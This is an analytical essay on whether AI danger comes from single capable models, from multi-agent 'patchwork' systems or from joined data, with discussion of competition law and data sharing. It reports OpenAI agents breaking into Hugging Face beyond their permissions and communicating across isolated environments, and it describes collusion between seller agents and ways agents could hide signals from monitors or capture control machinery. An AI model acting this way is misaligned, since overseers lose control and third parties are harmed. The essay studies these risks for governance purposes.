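Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Even the lower end of that wide interval is a real jump. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on simulated networks, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation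 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over earlier ones. Mythos Preview completed one of the networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Organisations with early access to the model reported far more of them. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

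The public evidence that Epoch AI collected covers what Mythos Preview can do but not what data it learned from. Anthropic's 2025 description of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, lists its training data as public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed, and data Anthropic generated. If Mythos Preview learned from a similar mixture, it drew on several sources, some of them closed. Nothing published shows whether those closed sources contributed to its hacking ability. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, attributes the jump in ability to a larger model and the passage of time.

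Mythos Preview is good evidence that one general-purpose model can be dangerous without access to any joined records, though it does little to show whether its developer could have made it from public data alone.

### Does a model do harm without access?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the danger comes from how a model is used, not from the model itself. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they use the example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The text of the email can be ordinary, and the harm comes from the page it links to. The request to write the email doesn't give the model enough information to distinguish a marketing department from a thief. They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters and browsers.

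Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this to very capable AI. They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that capability need not lead to power. Organisations decide what a system can access, and can limit this to what its task requires. They also expect firms to test an AI on unimportant decisions before trusting it with important ones.

Experience since Mythos gives them some support. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, stresses that AISI couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the networks AISI simulated were vulnerable. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. By October US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than at its launch, according to Epoch AI. Four months is a short time, and a survey of individuals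 is weak evidence about attacks on companies or governments. Still, anyone who thought capability alone determines the risk should have expected an increase.

An agent's access isn't fixed, because an agent that can break into computers can give itself permissions that nobody granted. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

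The agents got into another company's computers without permission, much as the single-model view predicts. According to IT之家, McCandlish says that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone left this incident outside regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the agents started with a lot of access. OpenAI had given them computers to work on and asked them to hack. In a chat window with no tools, the same model could not have attacked anyone by itself. So access matters, and limiting it at the start is a sensible precaution. But the incident undermines the assumption that a system's access stays where its operators set it. The better a model is at hacking, the harder it is to tell from its original permissions what it can eventually reach, including the hospital's and the bank's records.

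The incident is weaker evidence that the danger lies in a single agent, because several agents collaborated and it is unclear whether any of them would have got into Hugging Face alone.

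## The case that the danger comes from many systems working together

OpenAI kept the agents that broke into Hugging Face in separate, closed-off environments, but METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they had communicated anyway and carried out the attack together. Several researchers had already warned that a group of AI systems might have a dangerous ability that none of its members has alone. If they are right, the danger would remain even if every hospital and bank kept its records to itself.

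This view partly overlaps with the argument about joined data, because a coordinator that queries the hospital's agent and the phone company's agent is in effect joining their data. The separate claim is that systems can also combine skills. One system can find documents, another can write code and another can check the result, and together they may complete a job that none of them could do alone.

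### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler (2019) objected that studies of advanced AI usually imagined a mind pursuing its own goals. He started instead from the services that developers make, such as translation, each with a limited task. Making a new service is itself a series of tasks, and AI can take over more and more of them.

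Suppose a shipping firm needs to read Finnish customs forms and no existing service can do it. One system collects examples, another trains a small model on them, and a third tests the model. The firm has its service by the end of the week. If AI could do this for any task, the industry as a whole would have general ability, though no single system in it would. Drexler called this end point Comprehensive AI Services. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), state that "Automated service development is general intelligence".

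As in Yudkowsky's loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but here the improvement happens across many laboratories and tools, and no program has to rewrite itself. This is closer to Hanson's picture of an economy whose members build on each other's work.

Drexler only partly shares the fear of many systems working together. He wrote that AI services would bring ample risks, since they could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous all-purpose agent. But he thought services were easier to control than such an agent, because people can limit the information and resources each service gets, and competing services can check each other's work. He also argued that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt, even among very capable systems. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against his claim about collusion, although agents from one company that face the same test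 are probably among the most likely to cooperate.

### Systems that nobody designed as a whole

The philosopher Susan Schneider worries that AI services like Drexler's, each built deliberately, could together become something nobody decided to build. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) describes an "AI Megasystem Control Problem", in which AI services with different owners may organise themselves into a larger system that is opaque and escapes the usual alignment methods, which work on one AI at a time. She calls such megasystems weakly emergent, a philosophical term for behaviour that follows entirely from the parts but that nobody can predict in practice without watching the parts interact. She told *Nautilus* that she and Kyle Kilian had introduced the idea a few years earlier in the *Wall Street Journal*, to describe multitudes of agents from different companies, with different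 objectives, interacting on the internet.

The problem is one part of a broader argument about a "global brain", which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", meaning that it either surpasses people in everything or is a savant, far better than people at some things and worse at others.
2. One or more such AIs spread across the internet and become closely integrated with leading apps and search engines, forming a system that adapts as a whole.
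3. People connect to this system and exchange information with it in both directions, through anything from a phone to a brain implant.
4. Those people are then part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks today's language models are savants that already satisfy the first premise, and that the third premise is also true. This gives her a useful point against people who are waiting for an AI with the same range of abilities as a person. An AI can be superhuman in important ways without ever having that range, so they might not notice when one arrives.

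The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Schneider is less sure of it. She expects it to come true within five to ten years, but says it is hard to tell whether it already has, because a global brain could have hidden capacities. That makes the claim hard to test, since finding no sign of such a system would be only weak evidence against it. In her example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, integrates its own services into an "Alphabet Global Brain". Alphabet would own that system and could in principle switch it off, whereas a megasystem of agents from a hundred firms would have no such owner.

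### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed version of this case. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, may first appear as a patchwork of agents that each fall well short of AGI. One agent passes a task to whichever other agent has the right skill or tool, and if no agent can do the task, the agents break it into smaller pieces.

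In the financial report example, the coordinating agent never receives most of the filings, only a handful of figures and an analysis of the trend. This saves the coordinator a great deal of reading, but an early mistake can carry through to later steps. If the extracting agent reads thousands as millions, the agent that runs the code will correctly analyse the wrong number, and the coordinator may receive nothing that reveals the error.

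Permissions also partly explain why no agent could write the report alone. The agent that runs code could perhaps search for filings too if someone gave it a search tool. When the agents differ only in their tools, a single agent with every tool might do just as well as the group.

Tomašev and colleagues expect many agents for economic reasons. A leading model can do almost anything, but it costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often pick a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a firm has a million invoices to sort, and a leading model charges ten cents for each while a small specialised one charges one cent. The leading model would have to prevent more than $90,000 worth of mistakes to justify its price. Even if leading models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still be slightly cheaper. They therefore expect progress to consist largely of better ways to direct work among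 many cheap agents, and they describe AGI as a "state of affairs" in an economy rather than an entity.

How quickly this happens depends on the cost of putting agents to work. The network will remain sparse if that cost stays high, but if common standards for connecting agents bring it close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. Agents also have some advantages over human organisations. They can exchange information very fast, they may be copies of one model and so work toward the same goals, and a coordinator can deal with each of them without layers of managers.

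This is a good argument that there will be many specialised agents, but a weaker one that the danger will come from them. Price matters much less to a government that wants to break into one foreign ministry than to a firm with a million invoices to process, and the government would happily pay ten times as much for a better model.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, offer a mathematical reason to prefer specialists even if money is no object. A single model trained on many different tasks has to compromise between them. Suppose it learns from N examples that vary along D dimensions, while the most complicated individual task varies along only d. With K specialists and a router that sends each input to the right one, the errors shrink roughly as

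single model: N^(−1/D)
routed specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

With a million examples, D = 12, d = 3 and K = 10, the single model's error is about 0.32 and the specialists' is 0.1. The gap widens as N grows. But the derivation assumes that the router makes no mistakes, that the tasks separate cleanly, and that the single model learns nothing about how the tasks divide up. The last assumption is a strong one. FlexOlmo has a router and specialised experts inside one model, so an advantage for specialisation is not necessarily an advantage for separate agents.

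### How anyone would notice

A laboratory can test a new model before releasing it, but a patchwork might have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues think its abilities could build up slowly, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator, perhaps one built by an automated process. It might not need a coordinator if agents can find each other and buy each other's skills. The agents could also hire people for narrow jobs, such as manual work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the goals and the people only carried out pieces of the work.

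Their main sign that one has emerged is a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough different fields to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, and how often new collaborations produce a new kind of ability. They would also map which agents communicate and look for an "intelligence core", a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information. Since there may be no clear moment when one emerges, they would watch the trend as well as any fixed threshold.

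The map is the most practical of these ideas, but it is hard for any one company to draw. A company sees its own agents' messages and perhaps those that arrive from outside, but not messages between two other companies' agents. Capable agents might also learn where a threshold lies and stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the triggers secret for this reason, much as auditors don't announce which receipts they will check.

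When looking for the main sign of an emerging AGI, it is more revealing to compare a group of agents with one agent that has all the same tools than with each member alone. An agent with a calculator and an agent with a search engine can together answer questions that neither can answer alone, but nobody would call the pair an emerging AGI.

### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison. They tested five arrangements, or architectures, of agents:

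- one agent working alone;
- independent agents, whose answers the system strings together without checking them;
- a centralised team, in which a coordinator divides up the work and checks it;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with each other;
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct discussion.

The experiments covered 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the amount of computing that a single agent could use alone.

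The table gives the share of tasks a single agent completed, averaged over the models, and the best average Kim and colleagues report for a team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
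| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

Independent agents did worst at planning, completing only 17.0% of the tasks, a fall of 70.0%. The average effect of using a team, across all teams and benchmarks, was −0.3%.

The logs show why these two tasks were the extremes. Financial analysis divides naturally, so one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. In the video game Minecraft, where the task was to craft objects, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took only a moment to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the agent that did the crafting was useful, and the messages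 between agents used up the budget.

Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could already complete more than about 45% of a set of tasks. A good single agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordinating a team takes just as much work. This pattern holds up better under the paper's statistical checks than any of its others, though it has exceptions. For instance, a single agent completed well over 45% of the office tasks, but a decentralised team still did slightly better.

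The figures for errors need more care. Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 7.8 times in debating teams and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. These numbers do not mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong. They estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the agents' logs. For wrong results, the measure is

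error ratio = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

Across all six benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and independent agents 37.0%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0% against 53.4%). Centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time, so they failed almost exactly as often as single agents. Central checking therefore helps, but by much less than the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 suggest.

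These results give some support to the single-model side. More capable models did better in every arrangement, whereas adding agents often didn't help. Mixing strong and weak models didn't help much either. In a small follow-up on web research, centralised teams that mixed them scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model. Large groups also seem to need many more turns to finish a task. A single agent took about 7, and a curve fitted to the results predicts 69 for six agents and 157 for ten.

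But the equal budget makes this a test of efficiency, and danger depends more on what a group could do if somebody paid for it. An attacker who can afford ten agents doesn't have to split one agent's computing power among them. The equal tools are a bigger limitation, because Tomašev and colleagues have in mind agents with different tools and data. The hospital's agent can look up things that the bank's agent can't, however clever the bank's agent is. Kim and colleagues' experiment tests whether a group reasons better than one agent with the same access, which has little bearing on whether a group can reach more tools and data.

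The models are also old. The strongest in the main experiment, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all date from 2025. Kim and colleagues added the software and command-line benchmarks in 2026, and the 45% rule held in 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark, though with only 20 tasks in each. They tested newer models only on web research, where their formula predicted the teams' success rates to within about 6 percentage points on average. As models improve, a single agent will succeed more than 45% of the time on more tasks, making teams pointless for those tasks. People will then presumably give teams harder tasks, on which a single agent still fails most of the time, so the rule doesn't imply that teams will disappear.

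A lot therefore depends on whether the dangerous work is more like financial analysis or like Minecraft, and the answer will differ between kinds of harm. Compiling files on a million citizens is easy to divide among agents, because each file is a separate job and the agents hardly need to communicate. A break-in where each step depends on the last is more like crafting in Minecraft, although many agents can share the search for a way in.

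### Groups whose members each pass the test

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, points out that several models could each stay below a laboratory's risk threshold but exceed it together, just as two data stores can be harmless until someone joins them. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which Kasirzadeh examined, defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". A harm that needed two models, or that built up as many ordinary systems automated one field after another, would not fit that definition well.

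Kasirzadeh cites work by Jones and colleagues (2024) in which models judged safe individually produced harmful results in combination. A test of one model would miss this because it shows only whether that model can complete, or will agree to, a dangerous task on its own, not what another model could do with its partial answer.

Testing groups of models directly would take a huge amount of work. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, not counting the tools each might have, and no developer can test its model alongside a rival model that hasn't been released yet. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but warns against relying on simulations alone because their results may not carry over to the real world. An easier, partial solution is to lower the thresholds for single models, leaving a margin for whatever they might be combined with.

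When the models in a group have access to different things, the group affects more than the timing of the danger. When the group only combines skills that later models will acquire, someone who thinks a single model is the real danger can fairly say that timing is all it changes. If two models can do together this year what one will do alone next year, the danger arrives sooner but has the same source.

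The danger can also come from the goals agents pursue. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, describe "agentic alignment drift", in which agents that behave well individually come to collude when they interact repeatedly. They cite experiments in which language models acting as sellers divided up a market without being told to. Each agent pursued the goal it had been given, and customers lost out. A more capable model would not obviously behave better, and an audit of any one seller might find nothing wrong.

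Tomašev and colleagues suspect that a group of agents may nonetheless be easier to govern than one powerful model, because people can inspect the messages and payments that agents have to exchange, whereas a model's reasoning happens inside it. They propose making agents trade in a controlled market connected to the open internet only through monitored channels. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and trading would halt automatically if activity surged. An agent that runs code could call one that reads private data only through a slow, supervised gateway.

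These precautions are sensible, but they assume that the barriers between agents hold, which they did not in July. Pierucci and colleagues note that agents could also hide signals in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions, so a complete record of their messages would not always reveal what passed between them. The market would also need central machinery to check identities and apply the brakes. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful group of people, or the patchwork itself, could capture that machinery and switch off the safeguards.

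## The case that competition keeps data and models apart

If companies refuse to join their data, nobody can misuse the combination, and they often have good reason to refuse. A search engine that gave away its users' queries would help its rivals catch up. Those who expect competition to keep data and models apart therefore argue that rivals won't share their most valuable data. They add that where a company might be willing, incompatible formats and restrictive contracts get in the way, and the law forbids much of the remaining sharing.

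Companies have a reason to withhold data from competitors, but this is too narrow to support the forecast that data and models will stay apart. Suppose a map company's traffic data earns $10 million a year while no competitor has it, and $4 million once one does. Selling to a competitor would cost the map company $6 million, so if the competitor would gain only $5 million, no price suits both. A chatbot company that doesn't sell maps might also gain $5 million, but selling to it might cost the map company only $1 million. Any price between $1 million and $5 million would then suit both, and the map company could sell the same data again.

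So competition mostly discourages companies in the same business from joining their data. The hospital, the phone company and the bank in the hypothetical city don't compete with each other, and finding R. Okafor's treatment took records from two industries. Competition gives such companies no reason to keep their records apart, though privacy law and medical confidentiality may.

### Contracts and closed interfaces

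Under an exclusive licence, a data owner promises one buyer that nobody else will get the data. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies, reviewed public information about deals between AI developers and content owners. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) found that such promises are extremely rare. This fits the map company's calculation, since an owner who doesn't compete with the buyers earns more by selling to several of them. Reddit, a discussion site, made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI.

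A non-exclusive deal can still work like an exclusive one. After its agreement with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, the programs that visit websites and copy their pages, and demanded that Microsoft pay too. For a time, only Google could show Reddit's new discussions in search results. Radsch also describes licences that tie the data to one company's cloud service, or that pay the owner partly in credits for that company's AI tools. The owner remains free to deal with others, but switching becomes expensive.

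Companies can also close their programming interfaces, which let one program request data from another. X, formerly Twitter, restricted its interface and banned outsiders from using its posts to train AI, while sharing them with xAI, the company that makes the Grok models and later bought X. Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos breaks its rules, though it trains on them itself. In both cases the owner kept its data from rivals, as the forecast predicts, and joined it to its own AI business.

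### Websites that turn crawlers away

Crawlers collect much of the text that language models learn from. A website can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers by name and the pages each should leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three large public training sets. It measured the share of tokens from sites that fully barred at least one of seven organisations, five AI developers and two web archives. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, this share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in the year to April 2024. For news sites, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

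These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because they include sites that bar only one organisation. Among the largest sites in one training set, those that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, those that barred Meta held 4.1%, and those that barred Google's search crawler held only 1.0%. Few sites can do without a place in Google's search results, and Radsch argues that Google exploits this, since a publisher can't keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries without endangering that place.

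More recent studies cover different groups of sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (*Is Misinformation More Open?*, 2025) tracked news sites that a media-rating service considers reliable and found that 23% barred at least one AI crawler in September 2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025) looked at the million most popular sites. Lawenda (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026) crawled 3.4 million sites, big and small, with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses, and counted any machine-readable or written refusal of AI training.

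| Sites | Date | What they refuse | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable news sites | May 2025 | At least one AI crawler | Nearly 60% |
| Million most popular sites | August–September 2025 | OpenAI's training crawler | 10.6% |
| Czech sites | October 2026 | AI training | 3.82% |
| German sites | October 2026 | AI training | 0.70% |

The groups are too different for the table to show a decline over time. A newspaper has articles that a chatbot might replace and staff who can edit the file, whereas a village plumber has neither. Lawenda's rates are also somewhat too low. He took his lists from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and publishes the copies, and those lists leave out sites that block its crawler. A random sample of all registered Slovak domains suggested that the Slovak list missed about a third of the refusals.

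Many site owners did not choose to refuse. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech refusals and 71% of the Slovak ones to default settings that a shop platform or hosting company had chosen for its customers. These defaults are hard to describe as rivals guarding an advantage, and a platform or host could reverse its customers' refusals by changing a template.

Most of the Czech refusals (93%) also apply only to training, so AI search engines and assistants can still read the site. The pattern is similar but weaker among the popular sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 6.5% of them barred the OpenAI crawler that fetches a page when a user asks for it, while 10.6% barred the one that collects training data. Website owners seem to object less to AI systems connecting to their sites to answer a user than to having their data pooled for training.

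All of this depends on crawlers following sites' instructions. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a stricter system, describes robots.txt as a statement of preference that people expect to work as a licence, although it can't set a price or enforce anything. Some sites also refuse to send their pages to crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of the news sites blocked both of the Anthropic crawlers they tested, but the sites identified each crawler by the name it gave, so one with a false name would have got through. Refusing to send a page stops a crawler from copying it from the site, but the site can't take back a copy that a developer made in 2022.

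The barriers may nevertheless keep rising, because AI companies send websites so few visitors in return for the pages they crawl. In mid-2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's search crawler took about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent back. OpenAI's crawler took 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of the world's internet traffic, has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers.

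### Keeping data apart inside one company

A German case is the best evidence that data can stay apart within one company. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook (now Meta) to stop combining people's Facebook data with data from Instagram and from other companies' websites and apps without their consent. Until then, people had to accept this combination to use Facebook. Under the order, the company kept both sets of data but had to hold them separately unless users agreed. Herbert Smith Freehills' *German FCO forces Facebook to change its data collection policy* quotes the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, calling the order an "internal divestiture of Facebook's data".

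Meta fought the order for more than five years. It withdrew its appeal in October 2024, after Germany's highest civil court and the EU's top court had backed the authority on the main principles. By then, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), Meta had added settings that let people keep their Facebook and Instagram accounts separate without much loss of quality and exclude data from other websites. Meta still combines everyone's usage data for security, but only for a limited time.

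The European Union made a similar rule general in Article 5(2) of its Digital Markets Act. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Without a user's specific consent, a gatekeeper may not:

- combine personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from third parties;
- use personal data from one service in another that it provides separately, or the reverse;
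- sign people in to its other services in order to combine their data;
- use the data of people who visit other companies' services built on its platform to sell online advertising.

If someone refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask again for the same purpose within a year.

The rule has had some effect. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) notes that a significant percentage of users refused when gatekeepers such as Microsoft and Alphabet asked to combine their data. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between letting it combine their data and paying for a subscription. Meta has appealed, but it also promised to offer a version that uses less personal data, starting in 2026.

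Still, the rule allows companies to join data with the user's consent. It also covers only gatekeepers, of which there were seven at the end of 2025, and OpenAI was not among them. Even if it were, someone who links a bank account to ChatGPT to ask about spending has presumably agreed to the combination.

### Mergers and court orders

Companies that had reasons to keep their data apart have a reason to combine it once they merge. Microsoft bought LinkedIn and the programming site GitHub long before language models became big business, and according to Radsch it has since used content from both to train its AI. Article 5(2) may restrict what a gatekeeper does with personal data after such a purchase, but most computer code isn't personal data.

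Courts and regulators sometimes force a company to share data because it has become too dominant. In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, largely by paying Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default. He later declined to break up the company. Instead, he ordered it to give some rivals a one-time snapshot of its search data, as Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* explains that recipients must show they will use the data to compete with Google in search or AI.

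Google and the government have been arguing about the details since the final judgment, which Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* dates to December 2025. A court document of 29 May 2026 (US Department of Justice, 2026) lists some unresolved questions, including how often Google must disclose user data and who qualifies to receive it. That month Mehta refused to pause the order during Google's appeal, partly because any sharing was still months away. Both sides have since asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A company can evidently delay sharing its data for a long time even after it loses in court.

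Europe has gone further by requiring Google to share the queries people type, the results they see and what they click on, under a July 2026 decision described in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Providers of AI chatbots that offer search can apply. Google's proposal would have excluded them and removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and hardly anyone took it up. Google must now charge a price based mainly on the cost of sharing. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date.

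Google first has to remove names, exact times and search histories, and drop queries that contain rare terms such as street addresses. Each remaining user must also share a location, device type and language with at least 999 others. By Ohm's entropy measure, someone who knew only those three facts would still need about 10 more bits of information to identify the user, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. For 95% of users the group has at least 29,000 members, which leaves almost 15 bits. Recipients may not link the data with other data or train general-purpose models on it, and independent auditors will check compliance. If these rules hold, several more companies will have Google's search data, but none will have joined it to their other data.

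### Joining without handing over a copy

A company that would never sell its customer database may still answer questions about one customer at a time. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common format for doing this. The data holder runs a program, called a server, that lists the requests it can handle, such as "find payments in March". An AI application reads the list, sends a request and adds the answer to the model's input. The holder decides which requests to allow and for whom.

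A shared format removes much of the obstacle that incompatible systems once posed. If 20 AI applications each needed a custom connector for each of 500 services, developers would have to write 20 × 500 = 10,000 connectors. With one standard, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 520.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they can afford a holiday in May. The assistant finds a flight price in their Google mail, checks their work calendar, which Microsoft stores, and looks up their bank balance. Google, Microsoft and the bank have shared no data with each other, but the model's input combines this one person's data from all three while it works out the answer. Data can therefore be joined even when rivals keep their databases to themselves, as long as each company lets customers connect an assistant to their accounts.

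In practice it can be hard to tell an answer from a copy, as with ChatGPT's medical connection. A long series of answers can also amount to a copy. A program allowed 100 records per request could copy a million records in 10,000 requests, so a careful data holder will limit the number of requests as well as the size of each answer.

If most people in the city connect their accounts to the same assistant, its operator brings their records together. Someone who broke into the operator's systems might not need to break into the hospital's or the bank's.

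As forecast, competition also keeps data and models apart at the point of use. The Commission found that Google's own assistant had full access to important functions of Android, Google's phone software, which 60% of EU users have, while other companies' assistants had only restricted access. The July decision overrides these restrictions from July 2027, when users will be able to have a rival assistant book a taxi in another app or answer questions about a place they recently visited. Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act also lets users have a gatekeeper send their data to a company of their choice, continuously if they wish. European law therefore supports connections that users choose, although it restrains those they haven't chosen.

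### How few companies are there?

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who study the economics of AI, examined the market for large language models in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). By November 2024, they found, 17 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking. Barely a year earlier OpenAI had been far ahead. They nevertheless expect that economies of scale could push the market towards fewer firms. The reason is easiest to see in the average cost of an answer:

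average cost = F / n + c

Here F is the cost of developing the model, n is the number of answers it gives, and c is the cost of computing one more. If F is $1 billion and c is 1 cent, a company that sells 10 billion answers spends 11 cents on each, while one that sells a billion spends $1.01.

Alden Abbott and Satya Marar of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, doubt that this will produce a monopoly. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, they argue that developers must keep testing and updating their models, so costs that continue after launch matter more than they do for a social network. Freely available models also save newcomers much of the fixed cost, F. And unlike a social network, a chatbot is useful even if none of the user's friends are on it.

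Chatbot use looks much more concentrated than the number of laboratories suggests. Abbott and Marar cite a marketing firm's estimates for December 2025 that gave ChatGPT 61.3% of chatbot use, Google's Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. These three shares alone give about 4,130, and US merger guidelines call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. ChatGPT and Copilot both grew out of OpenAI's GPT models, so grouping products by underlying model raises the figure to about 5,670. The estimates are rough and a year old, but they would have to be very wrong for the true figure to be below 1,800.

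The need for computing power ties supposedly independent laboratories to much larger companies. Microsoft has invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon provides Anthropic with money, chips and cloud storage. In a 2025 report on such partnerships, US Federal Trade Commission staff worried, among other things, that a cloud company might gain access to sensitive technical and business information from the developer it supports. According to Abbott and Marar, the report also supports the theory that data from other services will give large technology firms a growing advantage as fresh public data runs short. The European Commission began investigating in November 2025 whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers.

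### Does data keep newcomers out?

Abbott and Marar think the theory that data is a barrier to entry is wrong. They count a cost of entering a market as a barrier only if it delays entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than intervention would. Under this strict definition, data is mostly an ordinary expense, like an oven for a bakery. A newcomer can buy it, license it, scrape it from the web or generate it.

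Their best evidence is that OpenAI overtook Google in chatbots even though Google had vastly more data about users. Google had once overtaken Yahoo with a similar disadvantage. They add that having the right data often matters more than having a lot of it. For example, a face-recognition system for a large American city will work better if it learns from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one race or sex.

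Some of their evidence is weaker. They describe Grok as trained entirely on data publicly available on the web, but the article they cite also mentions Musk's platform X, which no longer lets rivals train on its posts. And ChatGPT's success shows that a company could enter the market without Google's data in 2022, but not how much that data is worth to Google now that both companies have good models.

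Radsch divides the data that AI companies use into four layers: what their own services produce, what they license, what they take from the open web, and what their models generate. She argues that a company with all four can use each to improve the others. Google, for example, has 15 products with more than 500 million users each. Search queries can improve its language models, which then write summaries for search, and people's reactions to those summaries provide new data. A rival might match Google in one layer and still lack this feedback loop.

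Radsch claims that the layers complement each other. She gives many examples of companies combining data, but she doesn't measure how much worse their models would be without one of the layers. She also concedes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive as long as owners sell it to everyone.

Abbott and Marar can be right and so can Radsch, because a company can enter a market without a rival's data and still be at a disadvantage there. The European order may soon provide a partial test. If other search engines improve sharply once they receive Google's queries and clicks, lack of data was holding them back. If they hardly improve, Abbott and Marar's view will look stronger, though Google could reasonably be blamed if the anonymised data turned out to be poor. Neither result would reveal much about general-purpose models, because recipients are not allowed to train them on the data.

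### Few firms, joined data and one model

A small number of firms, joined data and a single model can each occur without the others, though people often treat them as the same development when they argue about competition.

Cloud computing has few large firms. Amazon and Microsoft store data for a huge number of organisations, but renting space from Amazon doesn't give a hospital and a bank access to each other's records, and the two may use entirely different models.

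Data can be joined without a dominant firm or a single model, as in Common Crawl, which has collected hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Many competing developers have trained models on it, so the number of laboratories is a poor guide to how separate their data sources are.

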